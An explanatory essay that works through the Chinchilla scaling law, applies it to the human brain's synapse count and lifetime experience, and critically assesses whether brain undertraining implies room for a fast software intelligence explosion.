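# Is the human brain undertrained by Chinchilla standards, and does that support a fast software intelligence explosion?

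## What does "undertrained" mean, and what is a software intelligence explosion?

A neural network is undertrained when it has had too little training data for its size. The word gained a precise meaning in 2022, when a team at the AI company DeepMind worked out how to split a fixed amount of computing between making a language model larger and training it on more text. They found that the large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. The result is called the Chinchilla scaling law, after the model the team built to test it.

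Several forecasters of AI progress, including Carl Shulman, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, have since applied the same standard to the human brain. By that measure, the brain has far too many connections for the experience a person gathers in a lifetime. They take this as a sign that AI software could eventually learn much more efficiently than people do. That would leave room for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the improved systems make the next round of improvements, and progress becomes very rapid without new computer chips.

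### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. During training, the model makes a prediction, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved it. Researchers score the trained model by its loss, a measure of prediction error.

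Training compute is all the arithmetic that this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gives the amount. For each token, every parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so making a prediction costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, another four. Hence:

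training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP under this rule. On a fixed compute budget, a developer who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. Running the trained model takes only two operations per parameter for each token, so the compute per token depends on the model's size, not on how much data it was trained on.

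### The Chinchilla study

Kaplan and colleagues also recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger, rather than to train them on more text. With ten times the compute, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. The models of the next two years fit that pattern. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion and the Megatron-Turing model had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on about 300 billion tokens. That is 1.7 tokens per parameter for GPT-3 and only half a token per parameter for Megatron-Turing.

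Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reopened the question with more than 400 training runs. Their models ranged from 70 million to 16 billion parameters and read between 5 and 500 billion tokens. The team estimated the best split in three ways:

- They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and noted, for every amount of compute, which run had reached the lowest loss.
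- They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Plotted against size, the loss forms a valley. Small models have too few parameters to make good use of the budget, while large ones use it up before they have read enough, and the floor of the valley marks the best size.
- They fitted a formula to all the runs, with one term for error that shrinks as parameters grow and another for error that shrinks as data grows.

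All three methods found that parameters and tokens should grow in about equal proportion. With ten times the compute, the model should be roughly three times larger and trained on roughly three times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of their disagreement with the 2020 advice to how Kaplan's team shrank the training adjustments over a run. The team used the same schedule whatever the run's length, which made short runs look worse than they needed to and biased the comparison towards larger models.

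The best ratio came out at about 20 tokens per parameter. These are some of the team's own projections:

| Parameters | Compute-optimal tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |

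Training data has to grow in proportion to model size, so a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the compute. The bottom row is also a large extrapolation, because its model is about 600 times the size of the largest one in the 400 runs.

The team then tested the law on a large model. Training Gopher had taken 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, and the three methods estimated that the best size for that budget was between 40 and 70 billion parameters. The team used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters (a quarter of Gopher's), on 1.4 trillion tokens (more than four times as many). On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%; Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in four. On BIG-bench, a broad collection of reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla scored 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. This is strong support for the law,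 though it rests on a single pair of large runs, and Chinchilla also had a slightly better training algorithm. No model in the study was trained on more than one pass through its data.

The 20-to-1 ratio has held up in two later reanalyses. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the original data from a published graph and found that the study's published formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter. This contradicted the study's other two methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The error arose mostly because the fitting routine had stopped too early, and a corrected fit gave a ratio of about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original study's parameter counts were ambiguous, by as much as 15% for some models. They repeated the analysis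 under each interpretation and got about 20 every time.

The rule therefore holds up well for language models of this type, but it is specific to the data they are trained on. Besiroglu and colleagues cite another team that found a lower ratio for higher-quality text.

### Cheapest to train for a given error

A model is "compute-optimal" if no other split between model size and training data reaches the same error with less training compute. Hoffmann and colleagues find the optimal models by drawing lines through all the combinations of size and data that give equal loss, then picking the point on each line that uses the fewest FLOP. A model trained on well below 20 tokens per parameter is undertrained, because a smaller model trained on more data could have matched its performance with less compute.

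A compute-optimal model can be less capable than an undertrained one. A model with one billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens is compute-optimal, but Gopher, which is undertrained, is far more capable because it was trained with thousands of times the compute. By the fitted formula, a larger model also has a lower error than a smaller one trained on the same text, so an undertrained model may be a good choice when no more text is available.

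The 20-to-1 ratio also doesn't minimize the cost of running a model. Larger models cost more to run, so a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model well past that ratio, spending more on training to save on each answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls such models deliberately overtrained.

To apply this idea to the brain, forecasters usually count each synapse, a connection between two nerve cells, as one parameter. They disagree about what to count as one data point of experience. Whichever unit they choose, calling the brain undertrained means that a smaller network with more experience could have reached the same ability with less total computation.

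### What counts as a software intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outdid people at all intellectual work would also design better machines than people can, and those machines would design better ones still. In a software intelligence explosion, better software alone would make AI progress accelerate, even with a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines whether this could happen once AI systems can do all of AI research and development.

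"Software" here means nearly everything except the chips, including the structure of the network, the training algorithm, the data, and the tools and prompts around a finished model. It also includes the split between model size and data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) counts this split among the algorithmic choices that affect training efficiency, and Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, names the Chinchilla correction as one of the easy gains that AI research has already used up. Software matters to forecasters because each round of improvement can be short. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new leading model, compared with years to build a chip factory.

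Writers disagree on what makes the process an explosion. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. Tadepalli requires a self-sustaining acceleration with compute and human labour held fixed. Davidson and colleagues set no threshold and allow for an explosion in which progress jumps to a much higher speed and then stays at that speed.

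### Effective compute and effective limits

Forecasters compare software gains by converting them into equivalent amounts of hardware. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better software. If a new method reaches the old performance with half the FLOP, effective compute has doubled, because the same chips now do the work of twice as many. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines it instead as the extra training compute a developer would have needed to match the performance without the better algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) extrapolates that such gains between 2014 and 2023 were equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, which is a little over four orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten.

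The measure is convenient but rather crude. *GATE* (2025), which describes an economic model of AI automation, lists some of the measure's limitations. One innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a small model and ten for a very large one, and a single number cannot show both. The measure also doesn't separate reducing the compute needed for an existing ability from reaching a new one, although progress on the first may well be quicker.

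An effective limit is the level beyond which software can no longer raise what a given amount of compute achieves. Nobody knows where it lies. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a self-described rough note, guesses that software could raise effective compute by about 12 OOMs, with the brain as a milestone. It starts from GPT-6, then a future OpenAI model, and assumes a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP by extrapolating from earlier GPT models. It estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. If one operation in GPT-6 were as useful as one in the brain, software could gain 5 OOMs just by catching up with human learning. The note adds 4 to 10 OOMs of room above the brain, and its first reason is that the brain is "severely undertrained". Regulation or diminishing returns could stop progress long before that limit.

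### Whether, how fast and how far

Discussions of takeoff often conflate whether progress accelerates, how fast it goes, and how far it can go. A toy model from Forethought's report on automated research helps distinguish them. In the model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. Later doublings take more papers because researchers find the easy ideas first.

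Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly the work gets harder. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 3, then 4.5, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in theory the process reaches infinity after eight months. Progress speeds up only if the work required less than doubles each time. Forecasters express this with r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress speeds up if r is above 1. Davidson and colleagues and Tadepalli, using different models, both put the chance that software alone exceeds this threshold at roughly one half.

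Progress can be fast even if it eventually fizzles. In Forethought's example, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Progress that accelerates from a slow start, by contrast, could take a long time to produce large gains.

How far progress can go depends on the effective limit. A loop that accelerates steeply but reaches its limit after a tenfold gain produces only a brief spurt. Davidson and colleagues link a higher limit to a higher top speed, because progress has longer to accelerate. The argument from the brain is mainly about how high the limit is, so it needs this link to support any claim about speed.

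### The argument in four premises

1. By the Chinchilla rule, the human brain has too little data for its size. It has many more synapses than a lifetime of experience can train in a compute-optimal way.
2. A learner with fewer connections and more data could therefore reach the same ability for less training compute.
3. AI developers can choose both the size of a model and the amount of its data, so AI software has room to rise well above the brain's training efficiency before it meets its effective limit.
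4. A software intelligence explosion that starts at about human level could therefore be large, and since it would have more room in which to accelerate, it could also be fast.

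## Who argues that the brain is undertrained, and why would evolution leave it so?

The idea that the brain has too little data for its size appeared soon after the Chinchilla law. Hoffmann and colleagues published the law in March 2022, and Rohin Shah's digest of AI safety research, the Alignment Newsletter, covered it that summer in issue 173 (MyPodcastData's *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* page dates the audio version to 21 July). Shah and some of his readers then discussed what the law implied about people. Their exchange included the claim that human brains are undertrained, at least on text, and the evolutionary explanation that a longer childhood probably puts an animal at a greater disadvantage than a bigger brain does. Later writers have largely kept this premise but drawn quite different conclusions from it.

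### From timelines to takeoff

At first the argument was about when AI would reach human ability. Some forecasters assumed that a human-level model would need about as many parameters as a brain has synapses, and used scaling laws to estimate how much data and compute training it would take. If the brain is undertrained, a much smaller model could match it, and human-level AI could arrive sooner. Sceptics immediately replied that brains might have better learning algorithms, and so follow a different scaling law.

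In the June 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, host Dwarkesh Patel asked whether animals follow a similar scaling law, with brain size in place of parameters and length of childhood in place of training data. Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, answered that a brain of human size would ideally get "many millions of years of education". He thought there was a fairly compelling argument that animals are badly undertrained compared with how a developer would train AI.

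Shulman said that brains still learn more efficiently than AI models despite being undertrained. He raised undertraining to explain why he expected larger models to reach human ability, and didn't use it to estimate how fast AI would improve afterwards. He does expect an intelligence explosion, but his case for it rests on how much extra research effort each doubling of performance has needed in the past.

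Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and deep learning, accepts a similar premise and comes out almost on the other side. Cannell has argued that the brain is already too big for a lifetime's data by the Chinchilla standard, so that making it bigger still would bring little. He also rejects the second premise of the argument. A smaller network can catch up by training for longer, in his view, but the total compute comes out roughly the same. (He also thinks larger networks learn faster from each new piece of data.)

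Cannell (2023), in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, calls a very fast takeoff possible but unlikely. He argues that over hundreds of millions of years, evolution has produced similar designs for intelligence in distantly related animals, and that AI researchers have since rediscovered the same designs. This makes it improbable that software many OOMs better remains to be found. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players by playing far more games than any person could in a lifetime. Cannell sees no sign that it learned more from each game. He is arguing against a takeoff that lasts hours or days, so he disagrees less than it may seem with people who expect one over months or years.

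Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden made undertraining an argument about takeoff in August 2025, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which estimates how far software could improve once AI systems have taken over AI research. Undertraining comes first in their list of ways that learning could become more efficient than a human's. The gain would be 4 to 5 orders of magnitude if the Chinchilla law applied to the brain, and they list it as 1 to 5. They concede that the best ratio for a brain might be completely different from Chinchilla's, but they find it very plausible that biological limits have left the brain significantly undertrained.

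*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* takes the top of its undertraining range from the scaling law, but most of its list is less firmly grounded. In an online discussion of the paper, one of its two authors said they had asked various people how large the gains beyond the brain might be, then had others review the guesses. In the same comment, the author called the estimates of the effective limits "especially speculative".

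### Sixty-three million years of education

Shulman didn't show the calculation behind "many millions of years", but Davidson and Houlden's figures give the same result. They estimate that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and assume a person takes in one data point per second.

10¹⁴ synapses × 20 data points per synapse = 2 × 10¹⁵ data points

2 × 10¹⁵ seconds ≈ 63 million years

Thirty years of life supply about 10⁹ data points, so the brain falls short by a factor of about two million.

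The result depends heavily on what counts as a data point. If each second counted as a million, because the eyes alone take in so much, the same brain would need only 63 years of training and would hardly be undertrained. Nor would a machine need 63 million years of training to match a human. That is the amount that would suit a network as large as the brain, and a network that received it should end up far more capable than any person.

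### The price of a longer childhood

No animal could live for 63 million years, but the evolutionary argument also has to explain why animals don't learn for somewhat longer than they do, or make do with smaller brains. Shulman's explanation begins with the risk of dying young. An animal that dies before it reproduces gets no evolutionary benefit from anything it has learned, and every extra month of learning is another month in which it can die. The risks multiply. If half the young die in each period of length h, the share still alive after learning for a time t is:

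share alive = (1/2)^(t/h)

Shulman's example is a small mammal or lizard with a 50% chance of dying every few months. The table uses three months as the interval and compares the animal with a developer training a model of fixed size.

| Learning period | Young still alive | Births per trained adult | Developer's compute cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% | 2 | 1× |
| 6 months | 25% | 4 | 2× |
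| 12 months | 6% | 16 | 4× |
| 30 months | 0.1% | 1,024 | 10× |

Shulman estimates that extending an animal's learning from three months to thirty carries an evolutionary loss of a factor of 1,024. That figure counts the loss from birth, and the factor is 512 relative to an animal that learns for three months. A developer, by contrast, pays only about ten times as much for ten times the training.

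In a simple model, the death rate limits how long an animal should spend learning. Suppose the value of what an animal learns grows as some power k of its learning time t, and it dies at a constant rate m. Its expected payoff is then tᵏ × e^(−mt), which is highest when t = k/m. An animal with half the death rate should therefore spend twice as long learning. In a dangerous environment the best learning period is short, even if the few animals that survived a longer one would benefit greatly from it.

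This fits life-history theory, which studies how animals divide their lives between growth and reproduction. Slate Star Codex's review of the psychologist Marco Del Giudice's *Evolutionary Psychopathology* describes a range from "fast" to "slow" strategies. Many fish produce thousands of young and lose nearly all of them to predators. An elephant spends two years pregnant, three years nursing and about ten years on some degree of parenting to raise a single calf. Where the young often die at random, selection favours growing up quickly.

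Developers' second advantage is that they can train a model once and copy it, whereas each animal has to learn almost everything afresh and most of its knowledge dies with it. Humans partly get around this through language and teaching. Shulman thinks these greatly increased how much our ancestors could learn per minute, which made both larger brains and longer childhoods worthwhile.

### The price of a larger brain

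Large brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, and a larger share in young children. Shulman points out that for most of history, famine and infectious disease killed a large share of people. Energy used by the brain was not available for the immune system or muscle, and a person who needed less food was more likely to survive a famine.

He also roughly estimates how much doubling the brain's size would raise cognitive ability. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10% across people and a correlation of 0.25 to 0.3 with cognitive ability. A doubled brain would be about eight standard deviations above average in size, which suggests a gain of about two standard deviations in ability, enough to lift an average person into the top few percent. It would also use something like 40% of the body's present energy budget, and Shulman doubts that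 the gain would have been worth the food to a hunter-gatherer, who also had to throw a spear and survive malaria. The estimate extends a weak correlation far beyond the range of brain sizes in which anyone has measured it.

The argument therefore depends on whether the burden of added size or of added training grows faster. For a developer they grow equally, since doubling either the parameters or the data doubles the training compute. For an animal, the energy a brain uses rises roughly in proportion to its size, while the disadvantage of a longer childhood compounds. Selection should then favor a larger brain and a shorter learning period than a developer would choose with the same total compute.

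### A weaker case for humans

The case is most convincing for small, short-lived animals like the one in Shulman's example. Humans face much lower risks. At an illustrative death rate of 2% a year, if a 20-year education were lengthened to 40 years, about a third of the people who would have completed it would die before finishing. That loss is smaller than the doubled compute bill that a developer would face. If the education were lengthened to 200 years, about one in 38 of them would survive to finish, even if nobody aged.

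Mortality alone therefore doesn't explain why human childhood isn't longer. A longer childhood also means that parents have to feed their children for longer and that the population grows more slowly. Ageing sets a limit as well. People do keep learning after they have children, though, and this doesn't delay reproduction. Nobody has compared these disadvantages with the brain's energy use on a common scale, so the claim that gathering more data would have reduced our ancestors' fitness more than growing a larger brain is plausible but unmeasured.

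The human lineage offers a small test. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and Cannell guesses that humans also spend perhaps twice as long training the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles much of perception and thought. By the Chinchilla rule, a brain three times as large needs three times as much data. Size seems to have grown somewhat faster than data, as the argument predicts, though one lineage and a rough guess are thin evidence. IFLScience's *Why do humans have such long childhoods* quotes a researcher who sees strong evolutionary pressure to extend childhood beyond that of *Homo erectus* and earlier ancestors. That would make sense if learning time was scarce and our ancestors became increasingly able to spend more time learning.

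### Too large an excess to explain

These pressures explain why evolution would favor an undertrained brain, but not by how much. A factor of two million is hard to explain, because evolution could also have closed the gap by shrinking the brain to suit its data, instead of giving it millions of years of data. At 20 data points per parameter, a billion data points suit a network of 50 million parameters, which is fewer than the number of neurons in a mouse and far fewer than the number of synapses.

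The Chinchilla formula also implies that most of the brain is close to useless. For a network of 10¹⁴ parameters trained on 10⁹ data points, nearly all the avoidable error comes from the lack of data. Cutting the network to a tenth of its size would increase that error by less than 1%. If the brain followed this formula, a person with a tenth of the synapses would be almost as capable and would save most of the energy the brain uses. Because people often starved, selection should have strongly favoured such a person. The burden of a long childhood explains why an animal would have too little data, but not why it would maintain a brain too large for that data.

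Under this law, extra parameters can only partly make up for missing data. Patel writes, in a passage quoted in the discussion of Gwern's *Scaling hypothesis 2* (2026), that even giving a compute-optimal model infinitely many parameters would reduce the data it needs by only about a factor of ten. Gwern, a writer on AI scaling, suspects that the brain's apparent excess of parameters is useful, because very large networks may generalise better when trained in the right way. If so, the brain follows a different scaling curve from Chinchilla's.

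### Evidence from other animals

Comparisons between species raise the same difficulty. A mouse, a monkey and a person probably take in roughly similar amounts of sight and sound in a day. Yet the visual and auditory areas of the cortex have expanded greatly in animals with large brains, which would bring little benefit if data were the main limit on what those animals could learn. Smell is an exception. Its share of the cortex tends to shrink as brains grow, which suggests that selection doesn't enlarge every area regardless of use.

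Longer lives explain some of the growth. A 30-year-old person has had about fifteen times as much waking experience as an old mouse of two, but has around a thousand times as many neurons. Either larger cortices extract much more from the same experience, or they do more difficult work with it. Either would be evidence against the idea that most of a large brain is wasted.

The best counts of neurons come from the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who dissolves brains and counts the cell nuclei left in the liquid. Humans have about 86 billion neurons, of which some 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. She describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain with no obvious new component. In most mammals, species with larger brains have larger and more thinly spread neurons. Primates have largely avoided this, so they can fit many more neurons into a brain of a given size.

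That lends some support to the evolutionary argument, because additional neurons require unusually few resources in primates, which favours larger brains. It also supports the broader view, shared by Shulman and Cannell, that humans became intelligent largely by scaling up an existing design and training it for longer. But counting neurons can't show whether a brain has too many of them for its data. That would require knowing how an animal's abilities would change with the same brain and more experience, or with a smaller brain and the same experience.

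Cannell sees a hint in whales and elephants that brains stop benefiting from size when they have only a lifetime of data to learn from. These animals are so large that even a huge brain uses a small share of their energy and fits easily in the skull. Yet their brains have levelled off at around the same order of magnitude as ours in neurons and synapses.

There are other explanations. An elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The elephant's cortex has only about 5.6 billion, a third of the human number. Shulman adds that whales have no hands and so have fewer ways to benefit from intelligence, which means natural selection would do little to enlarge their brains further even if they had unlimited data. The long-finned pilot whale, a large dolphin, fits the evolutionary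 argument better. It has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, more than twice as many as a human, and reaches maturity sooner. The argument predicts this combination of a large brain and a short learning period in an animal that can easily supply a large brain with energy.

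## How large is the claimed gain, and which figures does it rest on?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden estimate the gain at 4 to 5 orders of magnitude by putting 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ data points into the Chinchilla formula. Their arithmetic is sound, but other reasonable ways of counting a lifetime's experience change the answer by several orders of magnitude.

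### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues write a language model's error as a sum of three terms:

error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^α is the extra error from having too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra error from having too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly those two terms shrink as N and D grow. With α at about 0.35, using ten times as many parameters reduces A/N^α to a little under half its previous value.

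The other five constants come from fitting the formula to real training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues corrected the original fit, and the two sets look rather different:

| Constant | Original fit | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The replication's B is five times as large as the original's, but its β is also larger, so its data term starts higher and falls faster as training data increases. At a billion tokens the two fits nearly agree, with data terms of 1.12 for the original and 1.06 for the replication. The original paper prints β rounded to 0.28, and using that rounded value raises the data term by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

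For Chinchilla itself, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the replication's constants give a size term of 0.081, a data term of 0.075 and a total error of 1.97. The two terms are almost equal because Chinchilla's split of compute between size and data is close to optimal.

### Working out the gain

With 10¹⁴ parameters and 10⁹ data points, the brain's data term (1.064) is far larger than its size term (0.0065). The total error is 2.89, and the avoidable part, everything above E, is 1.071.

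The next step is to find the cheapest model with the same error. Training compute is 6 × N × D, so 1% more parameters costs exactly as much as 1% more data. Adding 1% to the parameters shrinks the size term by about α percent, and adding 1% to the data shrinks the data term by about β percent. At the cheapest point the two reductions must be equal, or the developer could save compute by shifting some of it from one to the other. So:

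α × size term = β × data term

This splits the avoidable error of 1.071 into a size term of 0.549 and a data term of 0.522. The model's dimensions follow:

N = (482.01 / 0.549)^(1/0.3478) ≈ 2.9 × 10⁸ parameters

D = (2,085.43 / 0.522)^(1/0.3658) ≈ 7.0 × 10⁹ tokens

Training this model takes 6 × N × D ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. By the same rule, the brain's training takes 6 × 10¹⁴ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The model takes about 49,000 times less compute to train, a gain of 4.7 orders of magnitude.

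Davidson and Houlden's appendix gives a figure of over 5 orders of magnitude from reading a chart and 4.5 from running Besiroglu's code. The original constants also give 4.5. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five runs from their main fit because the formula described them poorly, and including those runs gives 4.9. The choice of constants thus changes the answer by less than half an order of magnitude. A separate method in the original study, projecting from its training curves, also pairs a model of 400 million parameters with 8 billion tokens and 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

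The brain has two million times less data than the 20-to-1 rule recommends for its size, but the gain is only 49,000 because the more efficient learner doesn't receive enough data to suit 10¹⁴ parameters. It has about 340,000 times fewer parameters than the brain and gets about seven times as much data, and 340,000 divided by seven is about 49,000. Nearly all of the gain comes from making the network smaller, although "undertrained" suggests that the remedy is more training.

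### A small language model as the equal of a person

Taken literally, the result has the absurd implication that a language model with 290 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens, would match an adult human. A single modern AI chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second, so it could train such a model within a day. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a larger one, with 417 million parameters, just to compare two training algorithms. Models this small can write grammatical sentences, but they can't do most of what an adult can.

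The comparison looks no better at the brain's own compute budget of 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula's optimum there is about 74 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost the same as Chinchilla's. The formula gives Chinchilla an error of 1.97 and the brain 2.89, so by this measure a language model from 2022 is well ahead of a human being. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on the MMLU exam, much better than the 34.5% for average human raters but well below the 89.8% estimated for experts, and it couldn't have replaced those experts at work.

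The ranking may be right in one narrow sense, because the formula's error measures only how well a learner predicts the next token of a text, and people are surprisingly bad at that. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay by Gwern, notes that even tiny models such as GPT-2 appear to predict text better than humans do, while performing far worse on tests and in practical work. Predicting text as well as a person is evidently much easier than matching a person's abilities, and the argument from the brain depends on those abilities, which the formula doesn't measure.

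The calculation also applies the formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. The five runs that fitted badly had the fewest tokens per parameter, all below 0.4. Some had errors up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar compute, and the replication found no explanation. By Davidson and Houlden's count, the brain has 0.00001 data points per parameter, 40,000 times lower than 0.4.

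The argument therefore can't use the Chinchilla formula as it stands. It needs a separate law for brains, with its own constants but a similar trade-off between size and data. Even if brains followed such a law, the figure of 4.7 orders of magnitude would apply to them only if their best ratio of data to parameters was also close to 20 to 1.

### Cheaper or more capable

Davidson and Houlden use their estimates of efficiency gains to describe how much more capable AI could become with a fixed amount of training compute. They expect less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed level of ability. For example, no software could train a human-level AI with only the compute that GPT-4 uses in a single pass through its network. But the Chinchilla calculation measures this second kind of gain, since it estimates how little training compute a model would need to match the brain.

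The gain can also be measured as the extra compute a brain-like learner would need to match the best model that 6 × 10²³ FLOP can train. By the formula, a learner that kept the brain's ratio of 100,000 synapses to each data point would need about 37,000 times more compute, a gain of 4.6 OOMs. But a learner that stayed the brain's present size and lived longer would need only about 210 times more experience, or some 6,700 years of it, a gain of 2.3 OOMs.

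The second figure is much lower because a longer-lived brain would get more experience, which would correct part of the imbalance. The right figure to use depends on whether more experience counts as ordinary scaling or as part of the software improvement. The calculation that Davidson and Houlden report doesn't establish which is right. A gain of 2.3 OOMs would be about 200 times smaller than one of 4.6.

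### The gain is about half the number of synapses per data point

A simple rule explains most of the formula's behaviour. As long as the data term dominates, the cheapest equal-error model needs about seven times the brain's data, and its parameters number about 0.3 times the brain's data points. Its compute is therefore proportional to roughly 0.3D × 7D, while the brain's is proportional to N × D. Dividing one by the other gives:

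gain ≈ N / (2D)

With 10¹⁴ synapses and 10⁹ data points, the ratio of synapses to data points (N/D) is 100,000 and the gain is about 50,000. Each tenfold increase in the data count reduces the gain by a factor of about ten. The table keeps the synapse count at 10¹⁴ and uses the replication's constants.

| Data points in a lifetime | Parameters of cheapest equal-error model | Its training compute (FLOP) | Gain |
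|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁹ | 290 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 49,000× (4.7 OOMs) |
| 10¹⁰ | 3.2 billion | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 4,600× (3.7) |
| 10¹¹ | 34 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ | 450× (2.7) |
| 10¹² | 340 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 50× (1.7) |
| 10¹³ | 3 trillion | 8.1 × 10²⁶ | 7× (0.9) |
| 10¹⁴ | 20 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁸ | 2× (0.3) |

The rule fails towards the bottom, where the brain's size and data come closer to balance and little gain remains.

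The middle columns show a tension in the argument, because with the Chinchilla constants no row has both a large gain and a plausibly human-level model. At 10⁹ data points the gain is enormous, but the model that supposedly equals a human is a toy model. At 10¹² or 10¹³ data points the equal-error model is large and might plausibly match a person at many tasks, but the gain is only between 7 and 50 times.

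Davidson and Houlden enter undertraining as a gain of 10 to 100,000 times, so they don't rely on the top row alone. By the formula, a gain of 100,000 corresponds to one data point every two seconds, 1,000 (the midpoint on a logarithmic scale) to about 45 per second, and 10 to about 7,000 per second. This range allows for a lot of uncertainty about the data. In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the two agreed that it would be fair to use a much wider range for the total distance to the effective limits than their simulations did.

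### How many parameters does a brain have?

The estimated gain depends as much on the synapse count as on the data count, since ten times as many synapses add an order of magnitude to it. With 86 billion neurons and 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, the brain would have roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Davidson and Houlden's figure is at the lower end of that range.

That multiplication may still overstate the total, because most neurons have few synapses. About 70 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, and nearly all of those are tiny granule cells with only about five synapses each. The cerebellum also has around 15 million much larger Purkinje cells with 10,000 to 100,000 synapses each, but together these come to only about 10¹². The 16 billion neurons of the cortex add 1.6 × 10¹³ at 1,000 synapses each. Counting by region with low figures like these gives perhaps 1 to 3 × 10¹³ synapses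 for the whole brain, which lowers the gain to between 3.7 and 4.2 OOMs. If cortical neurons have 10,000 synapses each, the cortex alone has 1.6 × 10¹⁴ and the gain is about 4.9 OOMs.

It is also unclear whether one synapse equals one parameter. Synapses are noisy, and measurements of their size suggest that each can store about five bits. Chinchilla's training used 16-bit numbers for most arithmetic and kept a 32-bit copy of the parameters. Comparing these bit counts exaggerates the difference, though, because developers can often round a trained model's parameters to four bits with little loss of performance.

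Synapses can also do things that ordinary parameters can't. They change on several timescales at once, so one connection can hold both a brief trace of the last few seconds and a lasting memory. A neuron's branches may combine their inputs in complicated ways before the cell fires. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* mentions that many people take such findings to mean that each synapse is worth at least thousands of parameters.

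With a thousand parameters per synapse, the brain has 10¹⁷ parameters and the gain rises to 7.7 OOMs. This is perverse, because more capable synapses ought to count in the brain's favour, but the formula treats them as extra size without enough data to justify it. Gwern finds such high counts puzzling for a different reason. GPT-3 has roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the brain has synapses, and a far smaller fraction of the brain's parameters if each synapse is worth many. Gwern doubts that GPT-3 knows or does less than a hundred-thousandth of what a brain does, and finds a thousandth more plausible. But if a thousandth is right and each synapse is worth many parameters, the brain would seem to use its parameters very wastefully.

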